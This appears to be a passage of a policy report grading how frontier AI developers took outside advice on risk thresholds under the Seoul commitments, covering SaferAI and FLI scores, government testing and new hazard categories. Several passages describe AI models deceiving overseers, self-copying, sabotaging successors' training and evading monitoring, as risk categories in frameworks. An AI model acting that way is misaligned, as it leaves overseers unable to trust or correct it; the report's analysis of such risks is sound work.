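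In the new version, Naver takes special precautions for "high-impact" uses, as defined by South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. xAI similarly took a legal definition from California. Naver also says that it works with academics, government bodies and AI safety networks, "incorporating diverse external perspectives" into the framework. It names South Korea's AI Safety Institute as a partner in sharing experience, but doesn't report what the institute recommended. Outside experts also advise on safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes". These could include decisions about thresholds, but Naver doesn't name the experts or specify the decisions.

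### The three frameworks graded

| Passage | Party | Role | Grade | Counts under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42: list of hazards | METR, SaferAI | Narrowing the list | Documented effect | Yes, for the choice of hazards only |
| G42: governance and safeguards | METR, SaferAI | Advice on both subjects | Named party | No; not about thresholds |
| G42: future hazards | "Trusted external experts" | Advice on hazards (planned) | None | Not shown |
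| Cohere: feedback on the framework | Centre for Democracy and Technology; Ada Lovelace Institute | Reviewing the framework | Named party | Not shown |
| Cohere: argument about biology | Outside co-authors of the paper | Published research | Named party, but not consultation | No; commitment V |
| Cohere: adversarial testing | NIST, Humane Intelligence | Testing models (possible) | Named party | No; commitment I |
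| Naver, 2024: research partners | Two South Korean universities | Research on safety | Named party | Not shown |
| Naver, 2026: outside perspectives | Unnamed academics and government bodies | Not stated | Unnamed thanks | Not shown |
| Naver, 2026: high-impact uses | South Korea | Making law | Documented effect, but not advice | No; legal definition |

### IBM and Samsung

METR did not count either company's document as one of the twelve frameworks. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not set out a framework for managing severe risks. Such a summary can show who approves a product, but the Seoul commitments also require a company to decide what level of danger would stop the product.

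Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product instead of in a data centre. Such models are usually much smaller than the most advanced ones, so the document may cover systems outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI. Samsung's promise to publish a framework still applied. METR's short descriptions do not mention outside advice to either company, so it is unclear whether they received any.

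### Six signatories with no framework

On outside input, the right entry for these six companies is "not reported", because any of them could have taken advice in confidence.

Commitments VII and VIII leave less room for doubt because they are promises to inform the public. VII's exception for sensitive details hardly justifies withholding a whole framework when twelve other signatories have published theirs. A company could have kept VIII with a single sentence. Scattered statements on a company's website might satisfy part of either commitment, but they would not replace the promised framework.

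Developers also had clear guidance on what to disclose. Three months before the Paris deadline, the Frontier Model Forum advised them in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* to explain why they had chosen their thresholds and, as appropriate, how they had received input from experts or home governments.

METR gives no reason for any of the six omissions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about severe risks "distraction tactics" and argued that large companies use exaggerated fears to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. He has also said there is little scientific evidence for claims of existential risk, including that language models can help create biological weapons.

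These views could explain why Mistral has no biology threshold, but not why it has no framework. Cohere was also sceptical, but it published its reasons, which outsiders could criticise. Mensch has said that the biggest near-term risk is AI's influence on how people think and vote. Mistral could have written a framework with that as the main hazard and asked election specialists where to set a threshold.

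The three Chinese signatories are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, binding rules in China require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, correct their models and report incidents to the authorities. These rules do not specifically address catastrophic risks, but separate government guidance recommends strict control of advanced systems to prevent their use in developing weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

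Zhipu has also signed Chinese industry commitments, which the institute dates to July 2025. Companies that sign agree to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect data and monitor the software and hardware they use. The institute's summary of the provisions on safeguards and monitoring does not mention thresholds for severe risks or outside advice on setting them, so signing was not a substitute for publishing a framework.

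Zhipu has not published any thresholds that government guidance could have influenced, though it might argue that following such guidance counts as taking government input. The Future of Life Institute criticises the company for deferring entirely to the government on the most extreme risks, which the institute calls "complete passivity".

Zhipu's leaders do not dismiss those risks. In October 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The company also answered the institute's survey, and the institute found it more open than its Chinese peers. The institute did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, so its findings on Zhipu should not be applied to them.

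## How independent assessors scored the signatories

Among published assessments, the closest match to the trusted-actors clause is a criterion in SaferAI's study of twelve safety frameworks. It covers outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Eleven of the twelve developers scored 0% on it, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. The criterion is narrower than the clause, so these scores don't prove that almost no developers took outside advice.

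### SaferAI's method and scores

In a study by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. For every criterion, they published each framework's score, any relevant quotations from the framework, and their reasoning. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

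A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, 50% that it covers it moderately well, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria come from established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so low scores partly reflect how new AI risk management is.

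Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table also shows the scores on four criteria that concern outsiders.

| Developer | Overall | Guidance on acceptable risk | Outside validation of risk models | Outside vetting of test methods | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 75% |
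| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

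The overall score is almost useless for judging the clause, because guidance on acceptable risk makes up so little of it. That criterion is half of a group worth 20% of a larger group, which is worth 35% of one of the study's four equal parts:

*0.50 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.00875, or less than 1%*

A developer with a perfect record of consultation would gain less than one percentage point overall.

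### What the criterion covers

The criterion, numbered 2.1.2.1, is that developers "engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available". According to the appendix, the assessors looked for a structured process for seeking the public's views on the developer's risk tolerance, and for conditions under which the developer must get input from regulators.

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone kill 1,000 people. It can't measure that chance directly, so it uses a test as a warning sign and applies stronger safeguards if 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help. A biologist could advise that 30 is the right number for that tolerance without judging whether the tolerance is acceptable.

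The appendix briefly explains the scores. Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon, Cohere or G42 had consulted the public or regulators about their risk tolerance. They quoted Anthropic's thanks to "many external groups" but gave no credit for it, because the advice had to be about risk tolerance specifically. They gave Google DeepMind 10% because its yearly review draws on research and information from industry forums.

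That 10% is generous, since research and an industry forum are neither the public nor regulators. OpenAI scored 0% even though its framework lists the US government among those whose feedback may inform its thresholds, and government feedback is closer to what the criterion describes. The difference in scores is therefore not evidence that Google DeepMind consulted more widely than OpenAI.

Most developers also had not stated a risk tolerance precisely enough for anyone to advise on it. None expressed one as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI quantified severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it did not give the probability of such harm that it would accept.

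### Why naming outsiders earned no credit

G42 named METR and SaferAI as collaborators but scored 0% for guidance on acceptable risk. The two organisations had helped it refine its list of hazards, so Stelling and colleagues instead gave it 50% for outside validation of risk models, which are accounts of how an AI system could lead to harm. Anthropic also scored 50% on that criterion because it expected independent checks of the threat modelling behind its security against theft.

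The zeros are consistent with the outside help that developers reported, because advisers can help choose hazards, describe an attack or run a test without discussing how much risk is acceptable.

The quotations in the appendix are often more useful than the scores. For example, the passages METR quotes on Amazon's thresholds mention no outsiders, but the appendix quotes Amazon's promise to work with "governments, domain experts, and industry peers" to ensure that its thresholds take account of new threats. The promise links governments to thresholds, as the clause does. Because Amazon did not name a government or report any advice, the right entry is "planned; not shown".

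Magic planned to halt further development if a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of coding ability, and the company did not yet have adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. It said it might raise this threshold or change the benchmarks, but only with its board's approval and "with input from external security and AI safety advisers".

Advice on whether to raise the 50% figure would clearly count as calibrating a threshold. But Magic did not name the advisers, and the passage describes a procedure for future changes, so this too is "planned; not shown". Stelling and colleagues gave Magic 25% for outside vetting of its test methods, partly because of this passage, and 0% for guidance on acceptable risk.

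### Whether the criterion is a fair proxy

| | Trusted-actors clause | SaferAI's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Whose advice counts | Any trusted actor, including the home government as appropriate | The public and regulators |
| Subject of the advice | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable | The most risk the company will accept |
| What the developer needs | Input | A structured process, or conditions that make input compulsory |
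| Where the evidence may be | Anywhere | The framework only |

The criterion is a poor measure of compliance with the clause. A developer that spent a year working out its biology threshold with a university laboratory, as the clause intends, could still score 0%, while one that wrote an elaborate consultation procedure and never used it could score well.

The zeros are still important because they show that, on SaferAI's reading, no framework gives the public or a regulator a settled role in deciding which risks are "intolerable", the term used in the clause. That decision depends on how much risk somebody is prepared to tolerate, and a company that takes technical advice on a test still makes it itself. The study supports this conclusion, but it is not evidence that a developer took no advice on its thresholds.

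### Old versions and a conflict of interest

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so Google DeepMind could not get credit for announcing separately that it had collaborated with experts in government. A developer may also do less than its framework promises. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety evaluations, although it had committed in its framework to sharing the results.

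The study also measures only whether a commitment is present, so a developer could define a threshold clearly, set it far too high and still score well. The assessors acknowledge that reasonable people might give different scores, which is one reason they published their reasoning.

Several frameworks have changed since the study, so its scores may not apply to the current versions. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten as version 3, removing the thanks to external groups. xAI has also removed the credit it gave outside organisations for their help in the version assessed. Meta and Naver have published new versions too.

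SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so it had a conflict of interest in scoring the company, which came third. G42 received 50% for outside validation, partly for consulting SaferAI itself, and the assessors called its naming of its advisers "commendable". That criterion is worth 2% of the total, so the 50% added one percentage point. Without it, G42 would have scored about 23% and still come third. The conflict could also have affected other judgements, such as the 90% for external audit, though the assessors did not favour G42 on acceptable risk.

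### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Seoul Commitment Tracker directly assesses whether companies kept the promises they made at the summit. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced the tracker's findings on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing a framework. The group examined the sixteen original signatories and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every component of the promise.

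A company could fall into that group by missing one component or all of them. The finding is accurate about Mistral, xAI and Meta, although there were large differences between them. Mistral had published no framework, xAI had published a draft with placeholders for its thresholds, and Meta had published a framework with thresholds a week before the deadline.

The Midas Project summarised the promise as a commitment to adopt "red line" policies for evaluating risk. Its main finding does not separate outside input from the other components, so it can't show whether a company met the trusted-actors clause. The announcement also came before Anthropic's version 2.1, OpenAI's version 2 and xAI's first actual limits, so it is better evidence of what companies had done by the deadline than of whom they have consulted since.

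### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, under which developers must justify their approach to setting thresholds. This requirement is similar to another part of commitment II, that signatories should explain how they decided on their thresholds.

The institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. The institute recorded numeric limits for xAI but no reason for them.

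The finding on OpenAI needs qualifying because the company did describe a general process, though not how it led to any particular threshold. With that correction, the comparison supports the view that developers have explained their thresholds poorly, but they may still have consulted others. In the full report that December, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that companies still failed to meet basic requirements such as measurable thresholds and independent oversight.

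For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Seven of the nine companies are Seoul signatories:

| Signatory | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Seoul commitments are one of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, and they count towards the grade for information sharing, not the one for safety frameworks. The institute's experts graded whole areas and chose their own weights, so readers can't tell how much a company's record on the commitments affected its grade. The safety frameworks grade can also reflect factors other than a company's own framework. Zhipu has published no framework, and the institute attributed Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese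 regulation.

The institute urged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace descriptions with numbers. These recommendations concern the form of a threshold, not who should help to set it. Press coverage focused on promises to pause development near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' criticism that all four companies had weakened or dropped these promises. The promises fall under commitment IV, and a developer could break one even if it had taken good advice on where to set the threshold.

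The institute and SaferAI also disagree about some companies. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the institute graded Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because their study focuses on explicit commitments, which Meta worded more firmly, while the institute also considers research and reports on individual models. Agreement between the two assessments is not entirely independent confirmation, because the institute divides its framework grade into the same four parts as SaferAI's study: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. None of the four specifically covers who advised on the thresholds.

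## What governments contributed

Governments did a lot of testing, and in 2026 the United States set a classified threshold of its own. There is little public evidence that any government advised a signatory on where to set a threshold in its framework. In Seoul, ministers planned shared thresholds that could have given every developer a starting point, but these did not appear before the Paris summit.

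### The plan for shared thresholds

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months away.

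This was a weaker commitment than the companies', since signatories said they would set thresholds, while ministers only hoped to have proposals to discuss. In the UK government's closing press release, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the level at which risks become severe. If governments had agreed, for example, that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide an untrained person through making a toxin, a developer could have used that definition when deciding what it would not tolerate.

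Ministers recognised two sources of severe risk: models that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They did not list cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, although all three frameworks that already existed covered cyberattacks.

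The ministers also suggested criteria for judging a model, including its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it reaches. These criteria go beyond capability because the same model is more dangerous with weak safeguards and millions of users than inside a closed laboratory. The ministers gave no figures and did not say how to weigh the criteria against each other.

### What came of it

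The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops policy standards, did the work closest to the ministers' plan. It ran a public consultation from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*. In *Seeking your views*, the OECD asked whether thresholds based on computing power are appropriate, whether other types would be valuable, and how governments or companies could choose specific thresholds and measure real systems against them.

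The OECD also surveyed 166 experts, who rated their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. They wrote that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. A survey of this kind can show which principles experts share, but a developer setting a biology threshold still has to work out its specific value.

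The OECD and UK AISI organised a session on thresholds at a conference linked to the summit. The OECD's page for the session, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, described an international conversation about whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to put a shared understanding of risk into practice. Governments had been expected to bring proposals by then, but the discussion was still about whether thresholds worked.

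Experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the EU AI Office discussed thresholds in Paris with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Aviation has the kind of threshold that AI lacks. The American regulator requires that the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be no more than one in a billion per flight hour:

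*50 million flight hours a year × 1 in 1,000,000,000 = 0.05 failures a year, or one every 20 years*

Participants doubted that anyone could make this calculation for advanced AI. Models change quickly, there are few past incidents to count, and people use the same model for thousands of purposes. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds. Some also warned of groupthink, since developers had mostly chosen the same few hazards.

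The organisers ended with open questions, including how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Meta had published its framework and Google DeepMind had updated its own days earlier, so anything their staff learned in Paris could only affect later versions. Neither company names a government adviser in its current framework.

### Which government counts as home

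Google's home government is the United States, although Google DeepMind works in the same city as UK AISI and has a research agreement with it. If UK AISI advised Google DeepMind to lower its cyber threshold, that would count as input from a trusted actor but not as consulting Google's home government. For that, Google would need advice from an American body such as US CAISI.

The same holds for the other American signatories that work with the British institute. UK AISI publishes short summaries of its work with four of them:

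| Signatory | UK AISI's description of the work | Home government involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release (2024); improving model security (2025) | Yes, in the 2024 test |
| OpenAI | Testing o1 before release (2024); improving model security (2025) | Yes, in the 2024 test |
| Google | Research agreement with Google DeepMind (2025) | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | Evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand AI risks (2026) | Not mentioned |

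The American institute took part in the 2024 tests of Claude and o1, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's home government examined their models as a tester.

The same agency can be part of one signatory's home government and foreign to another signatory. The American standards agency NIST helped xAI identify steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which xAI could count as help from its home government. Cohere, a Canadian company, listed NIST as a possible tester of its models, but for Cohere NIST would be another kind of trusted actor.

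Developers have good reason to consult UK AISI, which has tested many of the leading models and has no American industry to promote, and the clause permits them to do so. A developer could reasonably value good advice from the British government over poor advice from the US government. But that is a weaker reason to leave out the US government, which has its own testing institute and intelligence about threats to the United States.

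### Agreements with the institutes

The public descriptions of these agreements concern testing and research and do not mention thresholds. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed to give the government early versions of their models. US CAISI would lead evaluations of the models' capabilities and security before release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements that gave the same institute, then under an earlier name, access to major new models. UK AISI's summaries of its partnerships do not mention thresholds either.

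A short public description can leave out a lot. People who spend weeks testing a model also talk to its developers. A government scientist may well have told a developer that its biology threshold looked too high, but neither side has reported such a conversation, so outsiders cannot give credit for it.

The most likely British channel for such advice was an invitation-only conference in November 2024, where UK AISI brought together companies and researchers to "accelerate the design and implementation" of safety frameworks. The call for papers included the question of who should set thresholds. Many signatories were due to publish a framework within three months, so comments made there would have been timely. The institute's announcement confirms the subject and timing, but it was published before the event, so it doesn't show what any company changed.

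In October 2026 UK AISI also published the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need, but following published guidance falls under commitment V.

### Nuclear weapons

Government advice is hardest to replace on nuclear weapons. A developer can hire biologists and security researchers, but much of what it would need to know about nuclear weapon design is classified, so its staff could not write a fully realistic test and might not recognise a dangerous answer. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem and has no nuclear threshold.

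In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The agency examined Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had jointly developed a classifier, a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations or medicine.

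The agency gave real help to a developer in its own country by testing models, which belongs under commitment I, and improving a safeguard, but this was not help with setting a threshold. A classifier sorts questions, whereas a threshold determines which models need stronger safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic did not credit the agency with the wording of its weapons threshold.

If the agency persuaded Anthropic to lower the threshold, Anthropic could say so publicly while the technical explanation stayed classified. That statement would earn the grade "documented effect", even though outsiders could not check the agency's reasoning.

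### The British tests of GPT-6 Astra

The clearest example of what UK AISI does for developers came on 1 December 2026, when it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing attacks. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way in.

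Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
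| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

UK AISI said its test results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that threshold in 2025 and had already given both models the rating, GPT-6 Astra by its release in September and GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch in November. UK AISI was therefore testing the models against an existing threshold, which belongs under commitment I. It is also not part of OpenAI's home government.

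The Astra models' unaided attacks on a simulated network come close to the new kind of attack on a hardened target that OpenAI describes as one route to "Critical". They provide less evidence about the other route, which requires attacks on many real critical systems. The simulated network had a configuration mistake, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Switching them off was the right choice for this purpose because OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of what the public version refuses.

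A test like this could still influence the next threshold, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework and its phrase "hardened targets" is open to interpretation. If OpenAI defined a hardened target as one at least as secure as Zero Energy, the institute would have helped determine how strict the threshold was, much as SecureBio's questions did for xAI's limit.

The institute could also advise OpenAI on how long a threshold is likely to stay useful. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a small network with weak defences. Less than eight months later, a model had completed Zero Energy too. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his team had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model crosses "Critical", the threshold no longer helps OpenAI decide which ones need more protection than the last. The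 company will need a higher threshold, and UK AISI is well placed to suggest one.

### America's classified threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners.

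Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) noted that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. The NSA probably knows more about serious cyberattacks than any developer does, which is the main argument for seeking government input. But IAPS, an American think tank, pointed out that the order did not specify which factors would determine the threshold or how much of the reasoning would become public.

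In August, the administration presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the government did not plan to publish it, including the thresholds, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

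This is the nearest any home government has come to setting a threshold for the signatories' models, but it differs from the thresholds in their frameworks. If a model crosses the government's threshold, officials may see it early, while crossing OpenAI's "Critical" threshold means that OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards. A model could be powerful enough to interest the NSA and still be well below "Critical".

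The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". For example, the NSA could tell a company that its model was far better at attacking power grids than the company's own tests had indicated, and the company could lower its cyber threshold as a result. That would be valuable input from a home government. Because the process is classified, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company reported it, which would take just one sentence in its framework.

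People with differing views on regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that if only the companies know the rulebook, "it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", although the order rules out mandatory licensing. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it.

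There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which methods work. These risks don't justify withholding the general definition of a covered model. OpenAI, for example, published its definition of "Critical" without including instructions for hacking.

### The White House accord

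On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Five of the companies are Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI), and the sixth, SpaceX, owns another signatory, xAI. The other five American signatories (Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic and Microsoft) did not sign the accord.

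*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed on dates at a December meeting with the administration's AI task force.

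| Deadline | What each company will do | Closest Seoul commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | VI |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | VIII |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | III |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | III |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | VI |

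None of these steps requires a company to set a threshold or take advice on one. The auditors will assess whether a company's controls work, and could find that they do even if the company applies them too late. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

The minimum standards could come closer to fulfilling the Seoul clause, because a standard for a control may have to specify when the company must apply it. If a company wrote that it would restrict access once a model could automate attacks on hardened networks, it would have set a threshold. If US CAISI had commented on the draft, the company would also have had input from its home government. But the published commitments do not give officials a role in commenting on drafts. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the advice may come mainly from competitors, as it does in the Frontier Model Forum.

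The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. A company that missed a deadline would face only embarrassment, as it would for breaking the Seoul commitments.

### The government channels graded

| Channel | Government body | Role | Grade | Counts under the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for shared thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | Calibrating thresholds (planned) | None | No; no agreed thresholds followed |
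| Paris discussions | UK AISI, with the OECD | General discussion of thresholds | Named party | Not shown |
| Conference on frameworks, 2024 | UK AISI | Advice on frameworks | Named party | Not shown |
| Agreements on early access | US CAISI | Testing models | Named party | No; commitment I |
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | National Nuclear Security Administration | Improving a safeguard | Documented effect, on a safeguard | No; safeguards only |
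| Zero Energy tests | UK AISI | Testing against a threshold | Named party | No; commitment I |
| "Covered frontier model" threshold | NSA | Setting the government's own threshold | Named party | Not shown |
| White House accord | White House | Agreeing controls and audits | Named party | No; commitments III, VI and VIII |

### Objections to government advice

Governments are customers as well as advisers. Trump's June order told officials to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get advanced AI for defending their networks. A government that wants a product soon may be reluctant to recommend a threshold that delays it, but it has to deal with the attacks if the product is misused. Its interest also depends on what the threshold triggers. An agency that wants early access to powerful models has a reason to set the "covered" threshold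 low, so that more models qualify, and to hope that a developer's threshold for halting release is high.

Another worry is that a developer could base its thresholds on advice that the next government disowns. Both the UK and the US changed governments between the Seoul and Paris summits. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order, which had required companies to share safety test results, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Less than a year and a half later, he signed an order inviting companies to submit their models voluntarily.

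Government priorities, however, change faster than the facts about a threat. An election does not change how many groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon, and the officials who track those groups usually stay in their jobs. UK AISI has continued to test models since the change of government in Britain. A developer can also record why it accepted a piece of advice, then check whether that reason still applies when the adviser changes.

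The objection that a government may want looser limits is harder to answer. Trump's order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and at the signing of the accord the president said that AI companies should police themselves. A government that sees AI as a race with China could advise its own companies to raise their thresholds. A developer that followed this advice would still comply with the trusted-actors clause, which calls for input but doesn't specify whether it should make the thresholds stricter or looser.

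The developer may reject the advice, since it is not binding, but this is difficult when the adviser also awards large contracts. A better protection is to consult several parties with different interests and publish what each recommended. A company could then show, for example, that UK AISI had favoured a stricter threshold than the US government, and say which advice it followed. This would not work for the NSA's threshold while it remains classified, because outsiders cannot tell whether it is stricter or laxer than the companies' own.

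## Whether outside input added hazards or adjusted thresholds

Between May 2024 and December 2026, signatories added at least seven hazards to their lists, dropped or demoted at least nine, and revised at least thirteen thresholds. They linked only three of these 29 changes to anyone outside the company, and none of the three added a hazard. METR and SaferAI helped G42 shorten its list, SecureBio helped xAI build the test for one of its thresholds, and unnamed readers prompted Anthropic to clarify a threshold. The four most recent additions followed new legal requirements, though the law explains some of them better than others.

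Anyone checking these changes has to compare the frameworks directly, because developers' change logs can leave things out. For that reason, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* against relying on OpenAI's own list of changes.

### Hazards added

| Developer and date | Hazard | Outside credit | Relevant law or code in place? | Already in another signatory's framework? |
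|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Automation of AI research | General list of sources, published later, naming only the Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes, Google DeepMind's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, in addition to biological ones | Unnamed experts, for the whole version | No | Yes, Anthropic's and OpenAI's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Deceptive alignment (a model that hides its aims from its overseers) | Unnamed experts, for the whole version | No | In a broader form, Naver's |
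| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Unnamed experts, for the whole version | Yes | OpenAI's, until April 2025 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None | Yes | Yes, Google DeepMind's |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Harmful manipulation | General process only | Yes | Yes, Google DeepMind's |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Loss of control | General process only | Yes | Yes, Google DeepMind's |

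The strongest case for outside input is Anthropic's 2024 addition of AI research. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that models able to advance AI development could cause progress too rapid for anyone to evaluate the risks, and could be an early sign that AI will soon automate research in other fields. Five months after the addition, Anthropic listed experts, forecasters and the Forum among the sources behind its choice of capabilities, including AI research, but it didn't record who had argued for which capability.

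The hazard Anthropic added in 2026 is sabotage. A model reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly use that position to make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) already mentioned misalignment, both as an example of a future risk and as something the company would have to address once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. The 2026 version gave misalignment its own threshold.

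OpenAI's two additions, loss of control and harmful manipulation, are in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. For loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers. A model reaches the highest if it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no levels, so it doesn't specify how much manipulation would be intolerable.

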